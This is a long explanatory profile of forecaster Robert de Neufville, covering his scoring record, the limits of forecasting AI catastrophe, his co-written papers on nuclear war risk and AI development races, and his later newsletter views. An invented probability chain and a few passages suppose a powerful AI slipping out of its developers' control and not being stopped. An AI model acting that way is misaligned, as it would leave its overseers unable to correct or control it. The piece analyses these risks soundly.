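# Robert de Neufville on AI risk, AI timelines and catastrophic outcomes

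## Who Robert de Neufville is and how his forecasts are scored

Robert de Neufville is a political scientist and forecaster who writes *Telling the Future*, a newsletter about forecasting and politics. He spent years working on the risk of global catastrophes, including nuclear war, pandemics and disasters that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. He is also a superforecaster, a label for people with exceptionally accurate records in predicting political and economic events. Since at least 2017, he has publicly discussed AI's dangers and AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach given levels of ability.

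Robert de Neufville is a superforecaster, which makes his probabilities of disaster sound more authoritative. Whether they deserve the extra trust depends on which of his forecasts anyone has scored, and how.

### Career

De Neufville earned a bachelor's degree in government from Harvard in 1992 and a master's in political science from Berkeley in 1996, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit where he later worked. He spent more than a decade in graduate school, mostly on political theory, and left without a doctorate around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. In 92 Report's *Robert de Neufville, Writer and Superforecaster*, an interview for his Harvard class, he described the humbling period of adjunct teaching and freelance editing that followed, first in California and then in Hawaii, where he still lived at the time.

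His association with GCRI began in about 2013, when he started compiling summaries of news about catastrophic risk. GCRI later promoted him to Director of Communications and paid for the work with a donation from Pattern, an AI company. He also did research there. He still held a position at the institute in April 2020, but in April 2022 The Metaculus Journal (2022), a podcast from the forecasting site Metaculus, introduced him as GCRI's former Director of Communications.

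By then he had started the newsletter. In an interview that same month, he told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that he had a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects, and that he had launched early because a war in Ukraine looked likely. He was still publishing the newsletter in August 2026. His older podcast, *NonProphets*, which he hosted with the superforecasters Atief Heermance and Scott Eastman, has wound down. It began around 2017 and reached its 102nd episode just before the 2024 US election. In the *NonProphets Holiday Reunion Special* (2025), de Neufville called it something the three hosts "used to do". Since December 2023 he has interviewed guests on another podcast, *Talking About the Future*.

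He also forecasts for organizations that sell or publish probabilities. After the 2024 election he said he forecast for Good Judgment Inc., the Swift Centre and occasionally Metaculus. More recently, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) described Preseen as the AI forecasting company he had been working with. Preseen runs an AI forecasting agent, a system that researches a question and produces a probability without a human forecaster. Such agents are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. De Neufville did not give his role at Preseen or say when he started. His work with a company that makes an AI forecaster is relevant to his judgments of how good such forecasters have become.

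### How a superforecaster earns the label

The label "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011 to find out whether anyone could forecast geopolitical events much better than chance. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of several competing research teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers, scored their forecasts and grouped the most accurate into teams. Roughly the top 2% became superforecasters. De Neufville heard one of them, Elaine Rich, on the radio and signed up in about the tournament's third year. He qualified in 2014, after his first season.

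He and the others practiced judgmental forecasting, which means estimating the probability of a well-defined event by research and reasoning rather than by a statistical model alone. A forecaster can do well on a handful of questions by luck, so the project needed a long test. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025), de Neufville put the requirement at around 100 separate questions, which took the participants nine months.

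He does not make much of the title "superforecaster". It is a trademark of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, and he has pointed out that many forecasters on Metaculus and elsewhere are just as good but never received it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville* (2020), he compared talk of "superforecasting" to a professional basketball player claiming to play "super basketball". In Policy Prompt's podcast *How to Predict the Future with Accuracy*, recorded in January 2025, he said he did not know exactly what the word meant.

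The method starts from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. If something has happened seven times in fifty years, a forecaster might begin with a 14% chance of it happening in the coming year and then adjust for whatever is different now. The hard part is deciding which past events count as similar, and de Neufville often tries several comparisons to see whether they give roughly the same number.

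### The Brier score and the 2016 election

Forecasters want to be well calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so that of all the events to which a person gives a 15% chance, about 15% happen. Calibration alone is a low bar, however. Someone who gives every candidate in a long series of two-way races a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated and of no use to anybody. The Brier score, which the tournament borrowed from weather forecasting, takes in both calibration and how far a forecaster manages to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For a question with *k* possible outcomes it is

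Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₖ − oₖ)²

where each *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome, and each *o* is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible result, and a forecaster who answers every yes-or-no question with 50% scores 0.5.

De Neufville's own worst result makes a good example. On the night before the 2016 US presidential election he gave Hillary Clinton a 97% chance of winning, which left 3% for anyone else. Clinton lost, so the forecast scores

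(0.97 − 0)² + (0.03 − 1)² = 0.97² + 0.97² ≈ 1.88

Had Clinton won, the same forecast would have scored 0.0018. He also recalled giving about a 30% chance that Britain would vote to leave the European Union that year. That forecast also favored the wrong outcome, but it scores 0.98, little more than half the penalty, because he was less confident.

They are expensive for a reason. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*. The average score to expect works out as

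2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The first part is zero when the forecaster states the true chance, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The second part is the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster faces, which is large for close races and tiny for near-certainties, so a Brier score means little on its own. De Neufville made the same point to the Future of Life Institute when he said that someone who forecasts sunrises will look brilliant. He thought the only good test was comparison with other forecasters on similar questions. He said his own score for the previous year was better than many other people's, but didn't give the figure.

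Published Brier scores also come on different scales. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that tracks its staff's predictions, uses a halved version in which chance scores 0.25 and the Clinton forecast would score 0.94. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) halves the score and makes it negative, so that higher is better. It then compares this with a logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. The choice of rule can slightly affect who counts as most accurate. In the paper's imaginary football match, Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster gave 55% to a Brazilian win and 45% to a draw; another gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. The first gets the better logarithmic score, having given the true result a higher probability. The second gets a slightly better Brier score, having spread the remaining probability more evenly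 over the other two results.

De Neufville called the Clinton forecast "terrible", but added, "Maybe that was the 3% thing that happened." He had given a 97% chance to thirty-odd events, and this was the only one that didn't happen. A well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong about once in every 33 forecasts at that level.

The defense is sound but limited by the small number of forecasts. If he made 33 such forecasts, with 32 successes and the Clinton failure, their average Brier score is about 0.059, almost exactly the 0.058 expected under perfect calibration. But a forecaster whose "97%" events happen only 94% of the time is wrong twice as often as he thinks, and if the events are independent, he would still have at most one failure in 33 about 40% of the time, compared with 74% for a well-calibrated forecaster. De Neufville also gave the count in conversation, presumably from memory.

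De Neufville may have a blind spot about American elections, a worry he mostly raised himself. He thought he should have seen in 2016, as the election analyst Nate Silver had, that the polls in several decisive states could all be wrong in the same direction. In 2024 he again thought Donald Trump would probably lose, and afterwards told Policy Prompt that he had probably been biased, because he found it hard to imagine why people would vote for Trump. The original tournament had asked no questions about American politics. A forecaster can therefore earn the label and stay well calibrated across a large and mixed set of questions, yet have a blind spot on one subject that matters to him. De Neufville says he forecast the 2022 midterms very well, so the blind spot, if he has one, does not cover every American election.

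The project kept the records during the tournament, but no outside party now checks most of his forecasts. He logs the ones in his newsletter on Fatebook, a website for tracking predictions, and has said that no one is really keeping score except him.

### Catastrophes, and what counts as his view

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that severely harms human civilization worldwide. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The informal term p(doom) means a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster.

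The scoring described above is hard to apply to p(doom). Two people who both say 10% may have different disasters or deadlines in mind, and often they give no deadline. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that older long-range forecasts were often stated too imprecisely for anyone to judge their accuracy. De Neufville himself said that superforecasters have proven their skill only up to perhaps two years ahead.

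Precise wording and a deadline would not solve everything, because the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this decade and another gives it 0.1%. Their estimates differ tenfold, and a government might reasonably spend very different sums depending on which it believed. Yet if the decade passes without a catastrophe, their scores will differ by only about 0.0002. It would take an enormous number of comparable questions to tell which forecaster was the better judge, and there aren't enough possible AI catastrophes to ask about. De Neufville's record is good evidence that he reasons carefully about uncertain events, but it doesn't measure how accurate his forecasts of AI catastrophe are.

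That leaves his arguments, which need to be attributed carefully. In the 2020 interview he spoke for himself, at length, to a host who could ask him to explain, so it is the best source on how he reasons about unprecedented events. But he was speaking off the cuff, and the interview shows only how he thought early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

The research papers from his GCRI years are more careful and harder to attribute. They have several authors, and a reader cannot tell who drafted a joint conclusion or who would have put it more strongly. De Neufville told the Future of Life Institute that his track record justifies his saying 10% on a forecasting platform, whereas an academic paper needs a persuasive argument. He could therefore have put his name to an analysis of AI risk without committing himself to any personal probability.

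The newsletter is the best source for changes in de Neufville's views, because he writes it alone and dates every post. But he also uses it to publish interviews and report other people's estimates, and his headlines do not always make the difference obvious. In November 2025 he ran a subtitle predicting that within months AI forecasters would no longer be clearly worse than human professionals, but the words were from his guest, Toby Shevlane, who builds such systems. The subtitle of a July 2023 post, "New estimates of p(doom)", leaves unclear whose estimates they are. The forecasts that Good Judgment publishes may not reflect de Neufville's views either. They are roughly the median of many people's answers after some statistical adjustment, so he may have contributed to one and disagreed with it completely.

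## The 2020 interview: what forecasting can say about an AI catastrophe

In April 2020 de Neufville talked for more than an hour with Lucas Perry, host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The interview is the fullest known account of his thinking about AI risk from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI came up only occasionally, and he gave no probability of an AI catastrophe and no date for any AI milestone. He talked instead about how much a forecaster can know about such a catastrophe, and was mostly modest about it.

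### No precedent and a short horizon

He said forecasters do well largely by relying on base rates and assuming that the near future will look much like the present. This works tolerably for pandemics. He took the Spanish flu, the Asian flu and Covid-19 as some evidence of how often bad ones occur, though the risk in 1918 may have been very different from the risk in 2020. But he had no base rate for an AI catastrophe because, he said, "It's never happened." His GCRI colleague Seth Baum made the same point about the worst catastrophes in general in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. The lack of a precedent doesn't make the chance zero, since every kind of disaster was once unprecedented.

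He was also wary of long-range forecasts. He said superforecasters had shown that they could beat other people up to about two years ahead, but nobody knew whether they could forecast usefully ten years out. He guessed that the same techniques would help, but it would take a very long experiment to find out. Even two years may be too generous, since Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that superforecasters did significantly worse on events more than 12 months away.

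There is a little evidence on the other side. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere cites a study in which experts predicted slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead. They earned a Brier score of 0.07, which he thought wasn't terrible. But forecasters can do well on slow-moving things by assuming little change, and an AI catastrophe would be a very large change.

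Waiting to see what happens wouldn't settle much either. De Neufville said that one can infer "almost nothing from an n of 1", meaning a single case. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, that barely favors a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance over one who gave it 10%. If it did happen, the evidence would favor the one who said 10% by ten to one, but after human extinction nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls setting a deadline and waiting "not wholly satisfactory" in that case. A long run of years without a catastrophe can even favor the less accurate forecaster. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. One arrives every 50 years on average, and until it does, a forecaster who always says zero has a better record than one who correctly says 2%.

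### Splitting the catastrophe into steps

De Neufville's remedy was to break the catastrophe into the steps it would require and estimate each one. He thought he might judge some steps more accurately than the whole. For nuclear war, he would ask which systems have to fail. He recommended the same approach for AI but didn't list the steps or put numbers on them, so the example here is invented.

Suppose that a catastrophe requires developers to build an extremely powerful AI by some date, then to lose control of it, and then to fail to stop it in time. A forecaster gives the first step a 50% chance. If it happens, she gives the loss of control a 20% chance, and if that happens too, she gives the failure to stop it 10%. The chance of all three is

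0.50 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

Doubling each of her estimates gives 1.00 × 0.40 × 0.20, or 8%, and halving each gives 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.125%. It is easy to be off by a factor of two on questions like these, yet the top of this range is 64 times the bottom.

This is the worst case, because unrelated errors partly cancel. If each step is equally likely to need doubling or halving, the right answer is 0.5% or 2% three times out of four. Beard and colleagues make the general point that multiplying the extremes together overstates the uncertainty. But the errors may well be related, since someone who is too gloomy about AI will probably be too gloomy at every step.

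The steps may also be related to each other. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal recalls that in 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by splitting the race into six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, because a candidate who survives the early ones has shown that he is stronger than he looked. Multiplying the estimates works only if each one assumes the earlier steps have already happened. In the invented example, the 10% has to be the probability in a world where a very powerful AI is already out of control, and a forecaster who pictures current AI will get it wrong.

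Real estimates can differ by much more than a factor of 64. Beard and colleagues describe two published estimates of the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple two-step model, which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Forecasting researchers writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as Jhrosenberg conceded that nuclear war is close to a textbook case of an event without useful statistics, but argued that breaking the problem into pieces still makes it easier to forecast. It also makes disagreements more specific. Two people who say 1% and 8% can find out which step they disagree about and look for ways to make that step less likely, even if neither number is right.

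### Whether the number is worth having

The most thorough attack on such estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They weren't answering de Neufville, but they start from a point he had already conceded, that no set of past events resembles human extinction by AI. His remedy was to split the risk into steps, which he described as deductive reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor think deduction needs a theory that nobody has. They make an exception for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable data or theory connects present AI systems to the chance of losing control of future ones.

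That leaves the forecaster's judgment, which de Neufville would support with a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success at forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI, and that ordinary scoring can't detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to show reliably that the first is better.

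The trillion figure depends heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, the better one would usually be ahead after about a thousand questions. Testing people on rare events is therefore possible, though laborious. But the questions would have to be about things like freak weather and bank failures, so the test wouldn't answer the stronger of the two objections, that skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI.

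Ben Recht (2026) takes the criticism of track records further in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*. He cites mathematical results showing that a mechanical procedure can produce well-calibrated forecasts by correcting its past errors, with no understanding of what causes the events. A good score would then be no evidence that a forecaster understands AI.

Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues for putting probabilities on one-off events, including an AI catastrophe. He argues that people can't avoid calling some things unlikely and others very unlikely, and that percentages are a clearer way to do this. Giving a percentage doesn't imply special knowledge, since we can give a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to one that may be biased either way, despite knowing much less about the second. Anyone who objects to giving AI catastrophe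 a 50% chance, he argues, must think they know something about it, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with this. They accept that people have probabilities, but object to governments using them to restrict what people do when nobody can justify those probabilities to the people affected. Alexander doesn't answer that objection. De Neufville's view of how to use forecasts comes closer to answering it. He thought policymakers were right to ask how he had arrived at a 78% chance, and he wanted forecasters to explain their reasoning instead of giving only a number. A forecast built from a chain of steps at least includes an explanation, although it may be a bad one.

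A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked in the comments how they could say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor had set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk, arguing that whoever wants restrictions has the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

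Others try to do without an exact figure. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. Forecasters can then be less precise, but someone still has to show that the chance is closer to 1% than to one in a million.

### Rounding small risks to zero

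De Neufville and other superforecasters made their forecasts on a platform that accepted only whole-number percentages. He said he rounded down to zero anything he thought had less than a half-percent chance of happening. This hardly matters for most political questions, but it means that a catastrophe with one chance in 250 gets the same forecast as one with one chance in a billion. A disaster with a 0.4% chance of happening each year would get a forecast of zero every year, although its chance of happening at some point in 50 years is about 18%.

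The Brier score is so insensitive to differences between small probabilities that forecasters have little reason to estimate them accurately. The logarithmic score is far harsher, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this penalty gives unsure forecasters an incentive to err on the high side.

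De Neufville's platform would have recorded some of the best-known estimates of AI risk as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor report that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a median chance of 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030.

Asking for percentages can also push people's answers up. titotal describes a survey of college graduates whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When researchers instead gave people from the same sample some examples of very unlikely events, such as dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. These weren't trained forecasters, and de Neufville believed that superforecasters have a better feel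 for small differences in probability. But he also said it was hard to forecast rare events accurately, or even to know whether one was doing it well.

### Kurzweil and exponential change

Perry asked about Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist known for bold long-range predictions about technology. De Neufville liked that Kurzweil went back and scored himself, but thought he expected change too soon, by about seven years in the predictions de Neufville had looked at. De Neufville attributed this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take. He said that even people who know about the fallacy and double their estimates find that the work takes twice as long as the doubled estimate.

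This was a rule of thumb about technology in general, and he immediately hedged it by saying that his skepticism might be "my own inability to handle exponential change". He had just watched experts struggle with exponential change in Covid-19 predictions collected by the news site FiveThirtyEight, where virologists and epidemiologists badly underestimated cases and deaths only a week or two ahead. Some gave perhaps a 5% or 10% chance to an outcome that would have required new positive tests in the US to drop from about 25,000 a day to about 2,000 within a week. De Neufville put the chance at basically zero. He said good forecasters simply fitted an exponential curve to the numbers and extended it, though he admitted that superforecasters had made the experts' mistake to some extent.

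On AI, his caveat has held up better than his rule. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Sempere had warned in 2023 that expecting slow change is a good habit for short-term questions but possibly a bad one for long-term questions, and that forecasters may not notice they have acquired it. Todd scored groups, so his result doesn't show how accurate de Neufville's own forecasts were. Faster progress also doesn't by itself show that catastrophe is likely. In the invented chain, it would raise the first number, the chance that developers build a very powerful AI by the deadline, but it wouldn't determine the other two.

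### Expected value and leaders who don't prepare

Perry asked whether governments should use forecasts to calculate expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability. If the catastrophe in the invented example would kill a billion people, a 1% chance amounts to 10 million expected deaths. Any error in the probability changes the expected deaths by the same factor, so the range runs from 1.25 million to 80 million.

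De Neufville favored weighing actions by their forecast consequences, with reservations. He said leaders want to know what will happen so they can plan for it, when they should plan for a range of possibilities at once. He also said an action's consequences go on indefinitely, so nobody can forecast them all. A disaster now might even prevent the birth of some future Hitler. He thought the calculation could only be approximate, and leaders would still need to win people over, but it was better than not trying. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a more extreme use of the method, in which people count all the lives that extinction would prevent and conclude that even a minute risk should outweigh everything else. De Neufville didn't argue for that in the interview.

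He doubted that leaders would prepare even for risks they understood. When a government prevents a pandemic, nothing happens, so the money looks wasted and voters don't reward politicians for spending it. Preparing for rare disasters also does little for a company's quarterly profits, and people find it hard to believe that something so outlandish could happen. Covid-19 was almost exactly the disaster that infectious disease experts had warned about, yet many governments were unready. He expected them to build new institutions afterwards and then forget, within a generation, why they had needed them. He also thought that people who stood to make money from AI might play down its danger and perhaps come to believe their own claims.

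## The research papers: AI beside nuclear war and other global risks

De Neufville helped to break down nuclear war into steps two years before he recommended doing the same for an AI catastrophe. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover every important way such a war could begin. He later co-wrote two papers about AI, one comparing it with four other global risks and one about competition between its developers. All three papers predate ChatGPT, and their conclusions belong to the co-authors jointly.

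### Fourteen ways to start a nuclear war

Baum and colleagues give several reasons not to trust the obvious base rate for nuclear war, which is one war, the Second World War, in the 72 years since the invention of nuclear weapons. Nobody had nuclear weapons when that war broke out, and nobody could retaliate when the United States used them. The risk also rises and falls with political tension. Several later incidents might have ended in nuclear war, which suggests a rate above 1 in 72. And if a large enough nuclear war had happened, there might be nobody left to work out the rate, so a past without one is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The first reason suggests that 1 in 72 is too high, but the last two suggest that it is too low.

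They therefore model the steps that lead to war. In one branch a state knows that it isn't under nuclear attack and strikes first on purpose. In the other it wrongly believes that an attack has begun and "retaliates". The expected number of nuclear wars per year is

λ = (λ₁ × P₁) + (λ₂ × P₂)

where λ₁ is the yearly number of events that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and P₁ is the chance that any one of them does. λ₂ is the yearly number of false beliefs that an attack is under way, and P₂ is the chance that such a belief leads to a launch.

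The deliberate branch has six scenarios. Nuclear war can grow out of a proxy war, a crisis without fighting, or a conventional war involving a nuclear power, and in each case the escalation may be intended or not. For example, NATO forces hunting submarines in a conventional war might have unintentionally threatened the Soviet nuclear forces based nearby.

The mistaken branch has eight scenarios. Four start with a real nuclear explosion that no government ordered: an unauthorized detonation, a bomb built by terrorists, an accident at home or an accident abroad. The other four are false alarms. A military exercise may look like an attack, and so may something harmless, such as the Norwegian weather rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. Staff can make mistakes, as when a technician loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer in 1979, or the equipment can fail. The distinctions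 matter because each scenario needs different preventive measures, so telling the other side about an exercise doesn't prevent a false alarm caused by a faulty computer chip.

To show how such a chain gets its numbers, the co-authors use Martin Hellman's 2008 model of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. From history, Hellman estimated that events capable of starting such a crisis occur 0.06 times a year, or about once in 17 years, and that a third of them become crises. History has no cases of the next two steps, from crisis to the use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, so he tried values from 10% to 50% for each. Multiplying these out gives

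low: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002 a year

high: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005 a year

That is between one such war in 5,000 years and one in 200. At a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), so the chance over a century is between about 2% and 39%. Baum and colleagues thought even this range was too narrow, because Hellman had based his first two numbers on only three possible starting events.

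They collected 60 historical incidents to help make better estimates, but it is hard to judge how close each one came to nuclear war. During the Cuban crisis, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch, but by others the submarine never came close to firing. Experts disagree about the other incidents too, and one has argued that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. The list also covers American incidents better than others, and conventional wars better than nuclear terrorism.

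The co-authors gave no total probability. They thought any figure would take "considerable guesswork" and would probably be badly wrong. As a forecaster, de Neufville did give a number for a much narrower question. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, he put the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill anyone by July 1 at 4%.

### What an AI model would lack

Two of de Neufville's colleagues, Barrett and Baum, drew the same kind of diagram for AI in a 2017 paper that he didn't co-write. The paper, which appears in Baum's annotated list *Academic Publications*, models the pathways to catastrophe from an AI that repeatedly improves itself.

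Filling in the numbers is the hard part. For the early steps of the nuclear model, analysts can use records of decades of wars, crises and false alarms. They can also use known procedures. In the American system, officers assess an alarm at one conference and may pass it up to a second and then a third, which includes a briefing for the president, and an analyst can ask how often alarms get past each stage. An AI catastrophe has no settled list of stages. Records of AI accidents could supply rates for the early steps, but AI systems change so fast that accidents with one generation may be a poor guide to the next. Someone would also have to judge how close each accident came to disaster.

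Missing a scenario is also a bigger worry for AI than for nuclear war. The total risk is a sum over scenarios, so leaving one out always makes the estimate too low. Every nuclear war has to involve one state attacking another with a nuclear weapon, which helps an analyst work backwards through the possible causes, but people who fear an AI catastrophe don't agree on what the last step would be.

Baum and colleagues point out that even without numbers, a chain of steps shows where people could intervene. De Neufville's two papers on AI are closer to this use of the method, and are mostly about why people might fail to intervene.

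### Four other risks

In *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* (2022), Baum, de Neufville and colleagues compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. The 2022 date is misleading because Baum announced the chapter in December 2019. De Neufville summarized it in a post for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

Biotechnology, like AI, is both risky and useful. The co-authors looked at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the safety of combining DNA from different organisms, and at the continuing dispute over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Both show how arguments over a risky technology may go. But the biologists at Asilomar were mostly academics, who can agree to hold back more easily than companies competing for customers.

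Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for a race to develop AI, since major military powers may come to see AI as equally important. They are a weaker precedent for controlling it, because AI has an enormous civilian market and anyone who obtains a finished system can copy it, while nuclear weapons have no civilian customers and require scarce materials that inspectors can track.

The lesson from global warming is that AI companies might play down the dangers of their products, as the fossil fuel industry did. De Neufville made this comparison in April 2020, when he told the Future of Life Institute that distrust of climate science was partly "a deliberate strategy" by people with an interest in fossil fuels, who had produced phony studies to create doubt. He said he and his GCRI colleagues had thought about how people with money at stake in AI might discredit its risks in the same way, perhaps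 sincerely, since nobody wants to believe that the source of their money is evil. He did not accuse any AI company of doing this. Baum had already written about the problem in two 2018 papers, and he summarizes one of them as finding that preventing misinformation about future AI may work better than correcting it.

The analogy is imperfect because climate scientists had measurements and broad agreement to set against the industry's claims, while experts disagree in good faith about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. That makes it much harder to show that a reassuring company is misleading anyone, and the company may turn out to be right. An AI company could also profit from exaggerating the danger, because calling a system dangerous makes it sound powerful.

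Asteroids are an encouraging precedent for AI. The idea of one destroying civilization once had a high "giggle factor", meaning it sounded too silly for serious people to discuss, but policymakers came to take it seriously. AI had the same problem. However, no industry made money from asteroids, so none had a reason to resist. Astronomers can also observe asteroids and calculate their paths, although Baum has argued that even this risk, the best understood of the global catastrophes, is less well understood than people think.

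That difference fits one of the chapter's general conclusions, that efforts to reduce a risk often depend on support from the people who would lose by them. The chapter also concludes that even an extremely severe risk may not prompt anyone to act. De Neufville probably shares this second view with his co-authors, since he told the Future of Life Institute much the same about governments and pandemics.

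### Races between developers

In *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) used the social science of collective action to examine what would make AI companies take precautions even if they stand to lose from them. Collective action covers situations where the result depends on what several people or groups do. Sometimes their interests mostly agree. For example, companies may argue over which technical standard to adopt, but they all gain from having a common one. In other cases, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each does better by acting against the group's interests.

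An invented case shows how this can happen with AI. Two companies are about to release similar systems, and each can either spend a year testing or rush. If they do the same thing, they split a market worth 10 points evenly. If only one rushes, it takes 8 points and leaves 2. Each decision to rush also creates a risk of accidents that costs both companies 2 points, because an accident damages the whole industry. A company's result is then:

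| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 5 | 0 |
| **Company rushes** | 6 | 1 |

A company earns one point more by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush and get 1 point each, when they could have had 5 each. The table also leaves out harm to the public, which neither company bears.

De Neufville and Baum treat only some AI races as harmful. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, de Neufville (2021) wrote that races could bring beneficial AI sooner, but become dangerous when a developer's interest in winning conflicts with everyone's interest in safety. In the invented case, if each decision to rush took 4 points from both companies instead of 2, each company would do better by testing, whatever its rival did, and competition would do no harm. Writing from inside OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) had argued in *The Role of Cooperation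 in Responsible AI Development* that competitive pressure could lead companies to spend too little on safety.

De Neufville and Baum reviewed three kinds of remedy, the first of which is government regulation. A fine of 2 points for skipping the tests would make testing the better choice in every case. But a national regulator may have no power over a foreign company, let alone a foreign army, and much of the research they reviewed was about races to build military AI.

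Private markets could have the same effect if customers paid 2 points extra for a tested system. But customers would need to know which systems had passed, which is hard if developers are secretive. More generally, the co-authors said that any system of governance should consider how open developers are about their technology. Customers will also pay mainly for their own safety. As de Neufville explained, private and public interests are easiest to align when a seller can limit a good to people who pay for it. Nobody can sell protection from a global catastrophe that way, because it protects everyone, whether or not they paid.

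The remaining remedy is for developers to organize themselves. Suppose the two companies agree to test, and each will rush in every later round if the other cheats. A company that cheats gains 1 point once, then loses 4 points in each later round. It does better by keeping the agreement if there is always more than a one-in-five chance of another round. The threat of losing those points may be enough for ordinary products, but it fails if the winner of a race gets an AI so powerful that there is no next round. People fear this outcome from races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Agreements are also harder to keep with more parties, and Baum lists a 2020 GCRI survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most subjects.

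De Neufville and Baum concluded that no single type of remedy would solve every problem and that a mixture might work better. This conclusion is sensible but not very specific, and de Neufville acknowledged that much work remained on designing systems to govern particular cases.

### No ranking of AI against other risks

None of this ranks AI above or below nuclear war. Baum and colleagues ask how much priority nuclear war should have relative to other global catastrophic risks, but they can't answer because they don't have a probability. De Neufville's summaries of the two AI papers don't rank the risks either, although he says one reason to study several risks together is the need to set priorities between them.

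He comes closest in his post for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where he says that AI and asteroids are both "risks of the highest severity". Severity doesn't include probability, and an asteroid strike could be just as deadly as an AI catastrophe but much less likely.

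## The newsletter from 2023 to 2026: AI danger, AI progress and a change of mind

De Neufville has written about AI in his newsletter since June 2023. In January 2025 he described his worries about AI on Policy Prompt's podcast. In July 2025 he thought AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026 he had changed his mind and thought it was close.

### What worried him in January 2025

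De Neufville told Policy Prompt that for most of history the global catastrophes to fear were natural ones, such as supervolcanoes and meteors, but that the big risk to people now probably comes from people. He named AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and didn't rank them.

De Neufville said he was "a little anxious" about AI. He didn't believe in a runaway singularity, the idea that AI will cross some threshold and quickly acquire almost magical powers, though he said very smart people disagreed with him. He worried more generally that people might not be able to control the effects of what they were releasing.

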